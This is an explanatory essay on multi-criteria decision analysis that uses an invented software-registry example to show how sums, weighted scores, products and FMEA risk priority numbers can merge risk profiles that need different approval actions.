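# Combining separate risk assessments into one approval decision

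## What is being combined, and into which decision?

Banks, hospitals, safety regulators and software registries all have to approve or refuse things based on several separate findings about risk. A bank officer reviewing a loan application considers the applicant's accounts, the size of the request and the record of past dealings. An anaesthetist considers several aspects of a patient's health before an operation. The findings often come from different people or tests and use different scales, and somebody has to turn them into one decision. The field that studies how to do this is multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research (the mathematical study of decisions in organisations). Much of its vocabulary comes from Bernard Roy, who published an early method in 1968.

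### The registry example

The following example is invented. A developer submits a software component to a shared registry, a public store from which other programmers download code to build into their own products. The registry's reviewers report on three *dimensions*, meaning aspects of risk that they assess and report separately:

- breadth of access (A): how much of a user's system the component can read or change;
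- doubt about its origin (O): how unsure the reviewers are about who wrote and published it;
- harmful behaviour seen in tests (B).

The component receives a *level* from 0 to 3 on each dimension, and a higher level is always worse. The component's *profile* is the list of its levels in the order A, O, B. A component with sweeping access, a well-documented origin and clean tests has the profile (3,0,0).

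The registry has four possible *outcomes*, from lenient to strict: approve, approve with restricted access, hold until someone has verified the origin, and refuse. A *decision rule* is a function that assigns one outcome to every profile. With three dimensions of four levels each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles, and the rule must cover all of them, including combinations that no reviewer has seen yet. The research literature follows the same convention. Belahcène, Mousseau and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multiple Criteria Sorting models and methods* that a procedure should cover every combination of levels, realistic or not.

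The registry has already decided what the outcome should be for four of the profiles. The *required action* is the outcome it would choose if it considered the whole profile.

| Profile (A,O,B) | What the reviewers found | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| (3,0,0) | Very broad access, nothing else wrong | Approve with restricted access |
| (0,3,0) | Nobody can vouch for the origin, nothing else wrong | Hold until verified |
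| (0,0,3) | Seriously harmful behaviour in tests, nothing else wrong | Refuse |
| (1,1,1) | A slight concern on each dimension | Approve |

By design, the levels in each of the four profiles add up to 3. The required actions are the registry's own judgements, and no calculation would prove a more cautious registry wrong if it refused (0,3,0) outright.

Most people would want a decision rule to be *monotonic*, meaning that a worse level should never lead to a more lenient outcome. Belahcène and colleagues give the example of exams. If one student passes, another whose marks are at least as good in every course must also pass. In the registry, if (1,1,1) gets approval, (1,0,1) must get it too.

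Monotonicity applies only if the outcomes have an order, and the order here is slightly debatable, since a developer might prefer a two-day hold to a permanent restriction. Colorni and Tsoukiàs, in *Rating or Sorting*, separate problems in which the classes are ordered from problems in which they are merely different. If the registry regarded "restrict" and "hold" as remedies with neither stricter than the other, monotonicity would not constrain the choice between them. The example treats "hold" as stricter because nobody can use the component during a hold.

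### What the numbers mean

Whether the levels 0 to 3 can be treated as quantities depends on the type of scale. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) groups scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing what they represent. For example, a length can be written in inches or centimetres. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) puts Stevens's principle, one should use only statistics that do not depend on which of these units was chosen.

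| Scale | What the numbers carry | Changes that do no harm | What one may compute | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Medians, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Also means and standard deviations | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
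| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Also statements such as "twice as much" | Length, weight, counts |

The registry's levels are ordinal. Level 2 on B is worse than level 1, but nobody has established that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. The reviewers could therefore have written 0, 1, 2, 10 in place of 0, 1, 2, 3, or 0, 2, 3, 4, and recorded exactly the same findings. The totals do not survive this:

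- with 0, 1, 2, 3, the profiles (3,0,0) and (1,1,1) tie at 3;
- with 0, 1, 2, 10, the broad-access component scores 10 and the slightly worrying one 3;
- with 0, 2, 3, 4, the broad-access component scores 4 and the slightly worrying one 6.

So which component has the higher total depends on a choice of labels that contains no information about either component. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, makes the same criticism of risk assessment in industry, where engineers routinely add and multiply such ranks. He argues that the numbers are placeholders for class labels, and that people who would never multiply the words "high" and "moderate" readily multiply the digits that replace them.

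Even the order of the levels can be unreliable if they lack clear definitions. Krisper's example is the car-safety standard ISO 26262, which grades how often drivers meet a hazardous situation. One grade covers situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver. It is unclear which grade covers a situation that arises six times a year, or how "most drivers" differs from "an average driver".

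Better measurement of each dimension would help, but it would not make the dimensions addable. Suppose the registry measured A as the number of files that a component can change, which is a ratio scale, and O as the probability that the stated author is false. Files and probabilities still have no common unit, which the teaching slides *Basic notions MCDA* describe as the usual situation. Someone would have to decide how many files count as much as a given increase in probability. *Questions guiding the choice of a multicriteria decision aiding method* (Roy and Słowiński, 2013) reports two projects in which the analysts concluded that they could not meaningfully recode the scales onto a common one. One project graded the urgency of repairs to Italian roads, and the other supported the triage of children with abdominal pain at a hospital in Ottawa. Both teams used explicit "if…, then…" rules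 on the original scales.

Stevens was less strict than his later reputation suggests. He conceded that researchers often average ordinal data and get fruitful results, and that banning the practice would probably do no good. The averages, he wrote, are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use his classification to decide which analyses are permissible ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of progress in data analysis. Adding ordinal levels seems to assume that the steps are roughly equal, which is sometimes a good assumption. It looks like a poor one for the registry, where the step from 0 to 1 on B might be an unexplained network request and the step from 2 to 3 might be the theft of passwords.

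### Deciding, sorting and ranking

Roy divided decision problems into three kinds, which *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) restates. In a choice problem, one picks the best of the available candidates. In a ranking problem, one orders the candidates from best to worst. In a sorting problem, one assigns each candidate to a category that exists beforehand, such as "good" or "bad". (Colorni and Tsoukiàs want to rename sorting "rating", since that is what banks and most other users call it.)

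Sorting compares a candidate with a standard, whereas ranking compares it with other candidates. Bana e Costa (1996), in *Les problématiques de l'aide à la décision*, points out that the best candidate in a ranking need not be good, and that a candidate's position can change when somebody adds or withdraws another candidate. He also notes that one can judge a single candidate against a standard but cannot rank it. In one case he worked on, an employer filling a computing post would rather reject every applicant than hire a bad one. Bana e Costa constructed five fictitious reference candidates, ranging from very bad to very good on every dimension, and compared each applicant with them.

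An approval body is normally in the employer's position. If the registry ranked each week's submissions and refused the worst 5%, it might turn away a harmless component with slightly broad access in a quiet week. In a week when attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious packages, most of them would get through because so many others were at least as bad. A ranking also requires the full set of candidates in advance, as Roy and Słowiński point out, while loan applications and emergency patients arrive one at a time, as software components do. The registry's one legitimate use for a ranking is to decide the order in which its staff examine the components on hold.

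Sorting cases into risk categories does not always determine what to do about them. The American Society of Anesthesiologists classifies patients before surgery into six categories of increasing risk. Belahcène and colleagues note that the category alone does not predict the risks of the operation, and it does not determine what the anaesthetist should do either. By contrast, Roy and Słowiński describe a case in which the categories came with instructions. A risk-prevention authority wanted to sort the land above old iron mines into four classes, from zones that need only a reference survey of ground level to zones that need continuous recording of underground tremors.

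A label such as "high risk" becomes a decision only when someone attaches an action to it. In the registry, the categories are the actions, so its decision rule determines the category and the action in one step.

### How far dominance goes

Some profiles can be compared without deciding which dimension matters more. One profile is worse than another *by dominance* if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. In symbols, x is worse than y if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every dimension i and xⱼ > yⱼ for some dimension j. (Texts about preferences use the opposite convention, in which the better candidate dominates.) For example, (2,1,0) is worse than (1,1,0) regardless of whether access, origin or behaviour matters most. Dominance uses only the order of the levels, so it works on ordinal scales.

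The 64 profiles form 2,016 pairs, and in 936 of them (46%) one profile dominates the other. With six dimensions of four levels each, the share falls to about 12%. An approval body that adds dimensions to be thorough must therefore settle more comparisons by judgement.

Dominance leaves the pair (3,0,0) and (0,0,3) open, because the broad-access component is worse on A and the component that misbehaved in tests is worse on B. It also leaves open the other five pairs among the four example profiles, because a profile that is worse by dominance must have a higher total, and these totals are equal. More careful testing would not help, since the levels are not in dispute. The registry has to decide how much broad access matters compared with harmful behaviour.

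In official British guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* tells analysts to check for dominance first and ask about preferences and weights afterwards, and *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* tells them to assess trade-offs if no option dominates. The lecture slides *MAUT Ordinal regression 2018* (2018) go further and call dominance the only objective information in a set of candidates. That is slightly too strong, since the levels themselves may rest on judgement, but reasonable reviewers do begin to disagree when dominance doesn't settle the choice.

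Given monotonicity, a few judgements determine many other outcomes. Because the registry refuses (0,0,3), it must refuse all 16 profiles with level 3 on B. Because it approves (1,1,1), it must approve all 8 profiles with no level above 1. Together with the judgements on (3,0,0) and (0,3,0), these fix 26 of the 64 outcomes. The four judgements also rule out at least one outcome for another 21 profiles. The remaining 17, including (2,2,0) and (1,1,2), could still receive any of the four outcomes.

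### Families of rules

The main families of decision rules differ in how they fill that gap:

- A *weighted score* multiplies each level, or a value given to it, by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with cut-offs.
- A *gate* is a condition on one dimension that a candidate must meet whatever its other results are, such as "refuse if B is 3".
- A *worst-of rule* gives the candidate the rating of its worst dimension, which presupposes that a 3 on one dimension is as serious as a 3 on another.
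- A *rule table* lists the outcome for every profile or group of profiles.
- A *voting method* treats the dimensions, or the people who assess them, as voters and follows, for instance, the majority.

They also differ in how much *compensation* they allow, meaning how far a good result on one dimension can make up for a bad result on another. *A totally non-compensatory multi-criteria method for evaluating and improving level of satisfaction* (da Rocha and Costa, 2025) gives the example of a meal whose beautiful appearance should not make up for its very poor taste. Roy and Słowiński reviewed twelve decision problems, most of them from their own practice, and thought good results could conceivably be allowed to offset a very bad one in only three, and in one of those only for part of the problem. This is their opinion, both of them developed non-compensatory methods, and the twelve cases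 are not a representative sample. The three exceptions were the siting of a nuclear power plant, the technical design of a rural water supply and the design of a chemical reactor. Each involved finding the best compromise among several designs or sites, which is not the registry's task.

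## When does combining dimensions hide a distinction that matters for safety?

Suppose the registry's reviewers add up the three levels and pass only the total to the person who decides. If the total is 3, that person can't tell whether the component has very broad access or steals passwords. Adding the levels has hidden a *safety-relevant distinction*, which is a difference between two profiles that require different actions. It also hides many differences that don't matter, so the registry needs a way to tell which hidden differences do.

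### The test

For a profile x, r(x) is the required action and s(x) is the summary that the decision maker receives. The summary can be a total, an average, a colour code or anything else calculated from the profile. Since the decision maker sees only the summary, the decision rule must be a function g of s(x).

Such a g can match the required action for every profile if and only if any two profiles with the same summary have the same required action. The proof is short:

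- Suppose that g matches the required action everywhere, and that x and y have the same summary. Then r(x) = g(s(x)) = g(s(y)) = r(y), so their required actions are the same.
- Suppose instead that profiles with the same summary always share a required action. For each value of the summary, let g assign the action that all the profiles with that value share. Then g(s(x)) = r(x) for every x.

The test works on ordinal scales because the proof doesn't assume that the levels are quantities. A way of combining dimensions fails the test if any two profiles have the same summary but require different actions.

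The registry's 64 profiles fall on ten totals:

| Total | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of profiles | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The ten profiles that total 3 include (3,0,0), (0,3,0), (0,0,3) and (1,1,1), each of which requires a different one of the four actions. If the registry assigns the same action to every profile that totals 3, that action will be wrong for at least three of these four.

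The other nine totals could in principle pass, but only if the registry became very strict. It refuses every component with level 3 on B, and each total from 4 to 9 includes at least one such profile. To avoid a conflict, it would therefore have to refuse all 44 profiles that total 4 or more, including (2,1,1), a component with fairly broad access and two slight concerns.

The total fails even though it has ten values and the registry has only four outcomes. A summary with four values would pass if each value stood for one required action. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act in each situation, has a similar result. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Li and colleagues with showing that merging all the situations that share a best action makes the problem as small as it can be without losing the best policy. For an approval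 body, though, somebody still has to look at the whole profile to work out which of the four values applies. Collapsing the profile is safe when the person doing it knows what each profile requires, but risky when they pick a convenient formula before finding that out.

A count of supporting sources can also hide how many sources were read. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) analyses systems in which a language model reads several sources about a case and the system counts how many support a conclusion. In its example, a source supports a true conclusion 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, the sources err independently, and the conclusion is true in 20% of all cases. If two sources support the conclusion, the probability that it is true is about 39% when three sources were read, but about 0.1% when six were read, because four of the six did not support it.

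Wu accepts that the problem disappears if silence carries no information, for example because the silent sources only report positive findings. The problem is also harmless if every case has roughly the same number of sources, but in the system he studied, cases had from 1 to 25. So whether a summary is good enough depends partly on which cases turn up.

### What the loss costs

The test gives a yes or a no, but an approval body will also want to know how much a "no" matters. Suppose only (3,0,0) and (0,0,3) occur, the decision maker sees only the total, and the choice is between restricting access and refusing. Restricting a harmful component, (0,0,3), causes a loss of 100, while refusing a useful one, (3,0,0), causes a loss of 10. The correct action causes no loss.

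The total is always 3, so the registry has to treat every component alike. If a share p of the components is harmful, restricting them all leads to an average loss of 100p per component, and refusing them all leads to an average loss of 10(1 − p).

| Share harmful | Restrict all | Refuse all | Best single action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 5 | Refuse | 5 |
| 1 in 11 (9.1%) | 9.1 | 9.1 | Either | 9.1 |
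| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | Restrict | 5 |
| 1% | 1 | 9.9 | Restrict | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.99 | Restrict | 0.1 |

With the full profile, the registry would restrict the useful components, refuse the harmful ones and lose nothing. The last column therefore shows the loss from using only the summary. Economists call this loss the value of the missing information, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) defines as the best expected payoff with the information minus the best expected payoff without it.

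The expected loss is 5 whether 5% or 50% of the components are harmful. At 5%, users bear the loss because the registry lets harmful components through, while at 50%, developers bear it because the registry rejects useful ones. If the registry counted only security incidents, its summary would appear to work perfectly at 50%.

The loss from using the summary is limited even as the harmful components become more dangerous, because the registry can always refuse everything, which never loses more than 10 per component. If restricting a harmful component lost 10,000 instead of 100, then at a share of 1% the registry would refuse everything and lose 9.9 per component on average. When the stakes are high and the decision maker knows it, hidden distinctions tend to lead to needless refusals.

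That holds only if the decision maker also knows p. A registry that believes 1% of its submissions are harmful will restrict them all. If attackers have raised the share to 50% without the registry noticing, this policy results in a loss of 50 per component. Using the full profile would avoid this mistake, because the right action for each profile does not depend on how common the profile is.

### A finer report never hurts, in theory

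In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell called one source of information more informative than another if, whatever the available actions and their losses, any expected losses achievable with the second source are also achievable with the first. He proved that this holds if one can produce the second source by further processing the first, which may include adding random noise.

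The theorem applies to a total because it is computed from a profile by adding the levels. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a proof sketch based on the fact that someone with the finer report can always generate the coarser one and then follow whatever rule they would have used with it. An official who has the profile (0,0,3) can add the levels to get 3 and do what the registry does with a 3, but no one can recover the profile from the 3 alone.

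The converse is harder to prove. It states that if one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, then such processing can turn the first into the second. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this only for two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein then proved it for sources with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed this restriction.

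The converse implies that many summaries have no overall ranking. For example, the profiles (3,0,0) and (1,1,1) have the same total but different highest levels, while (3,0,0) and (3,3,3) have the same highest level but different totals. Neither the total nor the highest level can be worked out from the other, so each is better for some decisions. Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, treat reports as ways of dividing the possibilities into groups. A report is more informative than another if it splits the other's groups more finely. They also point out that a report with more groups can still be less informative, so the number of grades on a scale doesn't show how good a summary is.

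Blackwell's result assumes a single decision maker who gets the finer report free and makes the best possible use of it. The result is also about expected losses, so an accurate-looking detail can lead to a worse outcome in a particular case.

### The case for collapsing anyway

Any rule that assigns four outcomes to 64 profiles has to merge some of them, so merging is not a problem in itself. For example, reviewers can report all profiles with level 3 on B as one group without changing the approval decision, because all of them require refusal.

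A test can provide real information without improving a given decision. In an exercise by Liang, two states are equally likely, one test identifies the true state three times out of four, and the payoff is 1 for naming the state correctly. With one test, the expected payoff is 0.75. If a second, independent test of the same quality agrees with the first, the probability of the favoured state rises to 0.9. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.5. But the expected payoff is still 0.75, because agreement only confirms the original choice and disagreement makes both choices equally good.

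The registry's costs make this effect stronger. Suppose half of the components are harmful and the registry has only a test of this quality. The chance of harm is 25% after one clean result and 10% after two. Both are above the break-even point of 1 in 11, so the registry would still refuse. A third clean result would lower the chance to about 3.6%, and the registry would approve. An approval body that stopped after two such tests would have paid for results that could not change its decision.

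Detailed risk assessment also takes money and attention. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, present a framework that scores the risk of actions by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as filling in forms or making payments. They argue that constant human oversight is impractical if agents are to act on their own. Their framework therefore stores scores and reuses them when the same action comes up again, which saves time and computation.

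The cost table shows roughly when the full profile is worth reading. At a share of 1%, the profile is worth at most 1 per component, so if reading and considering it costs 2 per component, the registry does better with the total. At 9%, the profile is worth about 9 and is clearly worth reading. I expect saving effort to be a weak reason for collapsing three levels that the reviewers have already reported, because reading three digits takes hardly any longer than reading one. It becomes a better reason when there are sixty dimensions or thousands of decisions an hour.

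Blackwell's condition that there is a single decision maker also matters. If the registry publishes full profiles, an attacker learns which check caught the component and can work on getting past it. A refusal without the profile reveals less. This is a reason to limit what outsiders see, but the registry's own staff can still use the full profile to decide.

A summary that suits one decision may also be too coarse for another. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (2024) proves this with a small example. Two options are worth 100 and 101 in situation H, and 0 and 1 in situation L. The second option is better by 1 in both, so someone choosing only between the options can safely treat H and L as the same. Now add an earlier choice between getting nothing and moving to H, or getting 50 and moving to L. Moving to H is better, because the best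 total is then 101 rather than 51. But if H and L are treated as the same, both moves seem to lead to the same situation, so getting 50 and moving to L looks better.

The registry could have the same problem. The profiles (0,0,3) and (0,3,3) both require refusal, so a single label "refused" is enough for the approval decision. But if the registry later wants to ask developers to repair their components, it needs to know which components have an identifiable developer, and the label doesn't show this. Keeping the profiles on file takes little effort and avoids repeating the reviews.

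A compromise is to report the profile of scores first and add a single number only where one is unavoidable, as on a leaderboard. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) recommends this, with a profile of eight scores, for world models, which are AI systems that predict what will happen if, say, a robot takes a certain action. Even when a single number is added, good scores on the lower levels should not make up for failures on the higher ones, which concern whether the predictions are useful for making decisions.

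### Adding a measure of concentration

As another compromise, AURA reports a summary together with a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread. Each dimension gets a weight and a score between 0 and 1. (An action can also have several contexts, each with its own scores, but the registry example needs only one.) The overall score is 100 times the weighted average of the dimension scores. The *concentration coefficient* is 200 times the scores' weighted standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the average. It runs from 0, when all the scores are equal, to 100.

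Satta Chiris and Mishra explain how to read the score and its variance together. A low score with low variance calls for no action or light monitoring. A low score with high variance means that one or two items account for most of the risk, and someone should review those items. A high score with low variance suggests a widespread problem that needs broad remedies.

To apply this to the registry, divide each level by 3 and give the dimensions equal weights. (This treats the levels as quantities, which they are not, but it is enough to show how the measure behaves.)

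| Profile | Required action | Score | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | Approve | 33 | 0 |
| (3,0,0) | Approve with restricted access | 33 | 94 |
| (0,3,0) | Hold until verified | 33 | 94 |
| (0,0,3) | Refuse | 33 | 94 |

The extra number improves on the total by separating the component with three slight concerns from the components with one serious problem. But (3,0,0) and (0,0,3) are equally concentrated, so the registry still can't distinguish broad access from password theft.

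The two numbers together divide the 64 profiles into 20 groups, each containing all the rearrangements of the same three levels. From these numbers, the registry can work out which levels the reviewers gave, but not which dimension received which level. Any other measure of spread that treats the dimensions alike would have the same problem, because swapping the levels on A and B doesn't change it. Unequal weights can separate these profiles, but somebody would have to justify the weights.

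The cut-offs can also undo some of the benefit of measuring concentration. Under AURA's sample thresholds, a score below 30 leads to automatic approval, a score from 30 to 60 leads to safeguards that depend on how the risk is distributed, and a higher score goes to a human. Suppose the registry adds a fourth dimension for legal problems with a component's licence, and the password-stealing component has none. Its score falls from 33 to 25, so the system would approve it automatically, even though its concentration is 87 and the guidance on reading the two numbers calls for a targeted review. AURA allows rules that override the score, so a careful user could prevent this.

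AURA also keeps the results for each dimension, in charts and in its output. In Satta Chiris and Mishra's worked example, an agent is about to submit someone's personal data to a sign-up form on an untrusted site. The overall score is 58 and the variance is 0.07, but the output also lists the worst dimensions: consent at 0.80, autonomy at 0.72 and reversibility at 0.55. The agent has to pause, ask the user to confirm the email address and verify the user's identity. Asking for confirmation is a sensible response to a problem with consent, which the overall score and variance could not have identified on their own.

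## What does a weighted score assume, and when is it justified?

A plain total fails on the registry's components because it treats every level 3 alike. A weighted score can treat them differently, because each dimension has its own weight. The score of a profile x is

score(x) = w_A·v_A(x_A) + w_O·v_O(x_O) + w_B·v_B(x_B),

where v_A(x_A) is a number for how bad the component's level on A is, and w_A is the weight of A. Decision analysts call this an additive value function. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, considers it perhaps the most intuitive of all multi-criteria methods, but warns that the arithmetic is much easier than using it appropriately.

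Suppose the registry gives levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 the values 0, 10, 40 and 100 on every dimension, and sets the weights at 0.2 for access, 0.3 for origin and 0.5 for behaviour. Each level then adds the following number of points:

| Level | Access (A) | Origin (O) | Behaviour (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The profile (1,1,1) scores 10, (3,0,0) scores 20, (0,3,0) scores 30 and (0,0,3) scores 50. If the registry approves profiles that score below 20, restricts from 20, holds from 30 and refuses from 50, all four profiles get the required action. So do the other 22 profiles whose outcomes follow from those four by monotonicity.

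The weights determine how much of one risk counts the same as a given amount of another. Raising access from 2 to 3 adds 12 points, and so does raising doubt about the origin from 0 to 2. The profiles (3,0,0) and (2,2,0) therefore both score 20, and the registry must be willing to treat them alike.

The registry also has to accept the result for (3,0,2), a well-documented component with very broad access and fairly bad behaviour. This component scores 40, so the registry holds it until someone has verified its origin, even though nobody doubts its origin. The score measures how bad a component is overall, but a hold only helps when the origin is uncertain. Different values could avoid this case, but somebody would have to notice it first.

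### Preferential independence

An additive score assumes that the trade-offs among some dimensions do not depend on the levels of the others. This condition, called *preferential independence*, can easily fail.

For example, suppose the registry approves (2,0,0), which has fairly broad access, but holds (0,2,0), whose origin is fairly doubtful. If both components also misbehave at level 2, the registry refuses (2,0,2), because a misbehaving component with that much access can do a lot of damage, and a hold would achieve nothing when the origin is already known. It holds (0,2,2) rather than refusing it, because that component can reach very little.

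No weighted score can reproduce these four decisions, whatever its weights, values or cut-offs. The first two require level 2 on origin to add more points than level 2 on access. In the last two, behaviour adds the same number of points to both profiles, so level 2 on access would have to add more than level 2 on origin.

The classic result on when an additive score exists comes from the economist Gerard Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959). It concerns preferences that are complete (any two profiles can be compared), transitive and continuous. If at least three dimensions matter and every group of dimensions is preferentially independent of the rest, an additive value function represents those preferences. Its values are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Raiffa and Keeney's textbook manuscript, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives,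 Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975), made this independence condition standard in decision analysis.

The theorem doesn't quite cover the registry, because the registry's scales have only four levels each. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) generalises Debreu's result and discusses the "connected" spaces that Debreu's approach relies on, which are roughly scales without gaps. With only four levels, preferential independence is still necessary for an additive score but no longer sufficient. The registry can instead test directly whether an additive score fits its judgements, by writing each judgement as an inequality between sums of points and using a computer to check whether any points satisfy all of them.

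With only two dimensions, the theorem needs a stronger condition on the trade-offs. Morton gives the example of someone choosing a house by size and price. If the house is cheap, they can afford to throw parties in the extra space, but if it is expensive, they have no money left for parties and the space just means more cleaning. The number of points for extra space therefore has to depend on the price.

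Sometimes a better choice of dimensions solves the problem. *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives* (Keeney, 1981) recommends finding out why the preferences depend on each other and then dividing or transforming the dimensions. In the registry, behaviour matters more when access is broad, so the reviewers could replace A and B with a single dimension for the damage that the observed behaviour could do. Someone would still have to judge each combination of access and behaviour, but there are only 16.

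### Where the values and weights come from

As with the earlier relabellings, writing 7 for level 3 would move the total of (3,0,0) from below that of (2,2,0) to above it. The labels don't show how large the steps between levels are, so someone has to judge their size.

Morton calls what is missing *strength of preference*. A thirsty person might slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefer either to no drink, so the scores for tea and coffee should be close together and the score for no drink far below. Other people can observe which drink the person picks, but not how strong the preference is. The reviewers therefore have to judge by introspection how much worse each level is than the one before. The values 0, 10, 40 and 100 mean that they judge the step from level 2 to level 3 to be twice as bad as the step from 1 to 2, and six times as bad as the step from 0 to 1.

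The weights need a similar judgement. The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends *swing weighting*, which works as follows for the registry:

1. Imagine a component with level 0 on every dimension.
2. Ask which dimension would be the worst one to raise from 0 to 3. The reviewers say behaviour, and that swing gets 100.
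3. Compare the other swings with it. The reviewers judge the swing on origin to be 60% as bad and the swing on access 40% as bad, so these get 60 and 40.
4. Divide by the sum, 200, to get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

According to the guidance, weights must not be based on importance alone. In choosing a family car, safety should get a low weight if all the cars under consideration are about equally safe, because it does little to separate them, even though most buyers would call it highly important. Similarly, a reviewer who says that behaviour is twice as important as access needs to specify which change in each they are comparing before the statement has a definite meaning. If the registry redefined level 3 on access to cover much milder permissions, the weight of access would have to fall, even if nobody's opinion about access had changed.

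The guidance measures each swing between the best and worst options being compared, which makes sense for choosing among them. An approval body should instead measure each swing between fixed levels. Otherwise, adding one terrible component would change the weights, and with them the scores of all the others.

Small changes in the weights can change which option ranks first. In the guidance's worked example, where higher scores are better, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Raising the weight of the second criterion from 50% to 60%, at the expense of two others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. However, the guidance lists C's score on the first criterion as 40 in one table and 80 in the next. With 40, C would stay behind A under both sets of weights, so this one score affects the ranking more than the change in weights does.

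Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, lists five ways to set weights. The paper rates documents that language models draft for investment banks on seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5, where higher is better. Two of the methods derive the weights purely from how the scores vary. These take little effort, but variation doesn't show how much a dimension matters. Ahuja considers it most rigorous to record which documents human reviewers accept and estimate from those decisions how much each dimension contributed. His default weights rest on practitioners' judgement, and his main results weight all seven dimensions equally.

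With equal weights, high scores can easily offset a very low one. A draft with six scores of 5 and one of 0 averages about 4.3, which is above Ahuja's suggested threshold of 4.0 for high-stakes work. He also adds a minimum score of 3 on every dimension, so that a high average can't offset one critical failure.

### When to multiply instead

Adding scores is wrong when one dimension determines how much another matters. Health economists, for example, measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of life gained by a factor for its quality. Morton explains that a weighted sum would not work because extending a life by zero years has no value, however good the patient's health would have been.

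Expected loss is also a product. If a failure has a probability of 10% and would cost £1 million, the expected loss is £100,000. This calculation requires ratio scales, because adding a constant to every loss could change the order of the risks.

Ranking risks by expected loss also assumes that the approval body is risk-neutral. A 0.1% chance of losing £100 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of £100,000. A large insurer might not care which it faces, but a small company that couldn't survive losing £100 million should.

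Multiplying the registry's levels would work badly, because 37 of the 64 profiles contain a 0 and would get a product of 0. The password-stealing component (0,0,3) would get the same score as a component rated (0,0,0). Renumbering the levels from 1 to 4 removes the zeros, but the password stealer (1 × 1 × 4 = 4) would then score as less risky than the component with three slight concerns (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

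Weights also work differently in a product than in a sum. Doubling every severity rating doubles every product, so the order doesn't change. Giving one dimension more influence requires raising it to a power.

The *geometric mean* of three numbers is the cube root of their product. It ranks profiles in the same order as the product, but stays within the range of the original ratings. People often choose it because a single bad score affects it more than it affects the ordinary average, which is true if higher scores are better. On a scale from 1 to 10, the scores (10,10,1) have an ordinary average of 7 and a geometric mean of 4.6, so they rank below (6,6,6) under the geometric mean but above it under the average.

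If higher scores are worse, the effect is reversed. The risk levels (10,1,1) have an ordinary average of 4 and a geometric mean of 2.2, while (3,3,3) gives 3 either way. The geometric mean therefore makes the profile with one extreme problem look milder than the uniform one. An approval body that wants the geometric mean's usual effect should first convert its risk levels into safety scores.

### The risk priority number

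The best-known score made by multiplying ratings is the *risk priority number*, which comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways a product or process could fail, then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect in advance. They multiply the three ratings and traditionally deal with the highest numbers first. The method goes back to a US military standard, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s (Barsalou, 2022, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*).

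The three ratings are ordinal, so their product is not an expected loss. It would be one if severity were a sum of money and the other two ratings were the probabilities that the failure occurs and goes undetected. In *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, Franceschini and Galetto (2001) point out that (8,1,1) and (2,2,2) both give 8, and ask whether anyone would consider them equally dangerous. On the severity scale they reproduce, 8 means that the product no longer works and 2 means a very slight effect that doesn't annoy the customer.

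The number also looks more precise than it is. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, notes that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, with up to 24 combinations sharing a product. For example, 15 combinations give 360, a higher product than 862 other combinations give. One of the 15 describes a dangerous failure that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three, and that engineers have a fairly good chance of catching at the design stage. Another describes a flaw in fit and finish that is just as common but impossible to catch at that stage.

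Using fewer rating levels doesn't solve the problem. One of Wheeler's clients switched to the ratings 1, 3, 6 and 9, and the 64 combinations then gave only 16 different products. The paper *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* adds that the effect of a small change in one rating depends on the other two. Raising the detection rating from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the product if the other two ratings are 1, but 100 if they are both 10.

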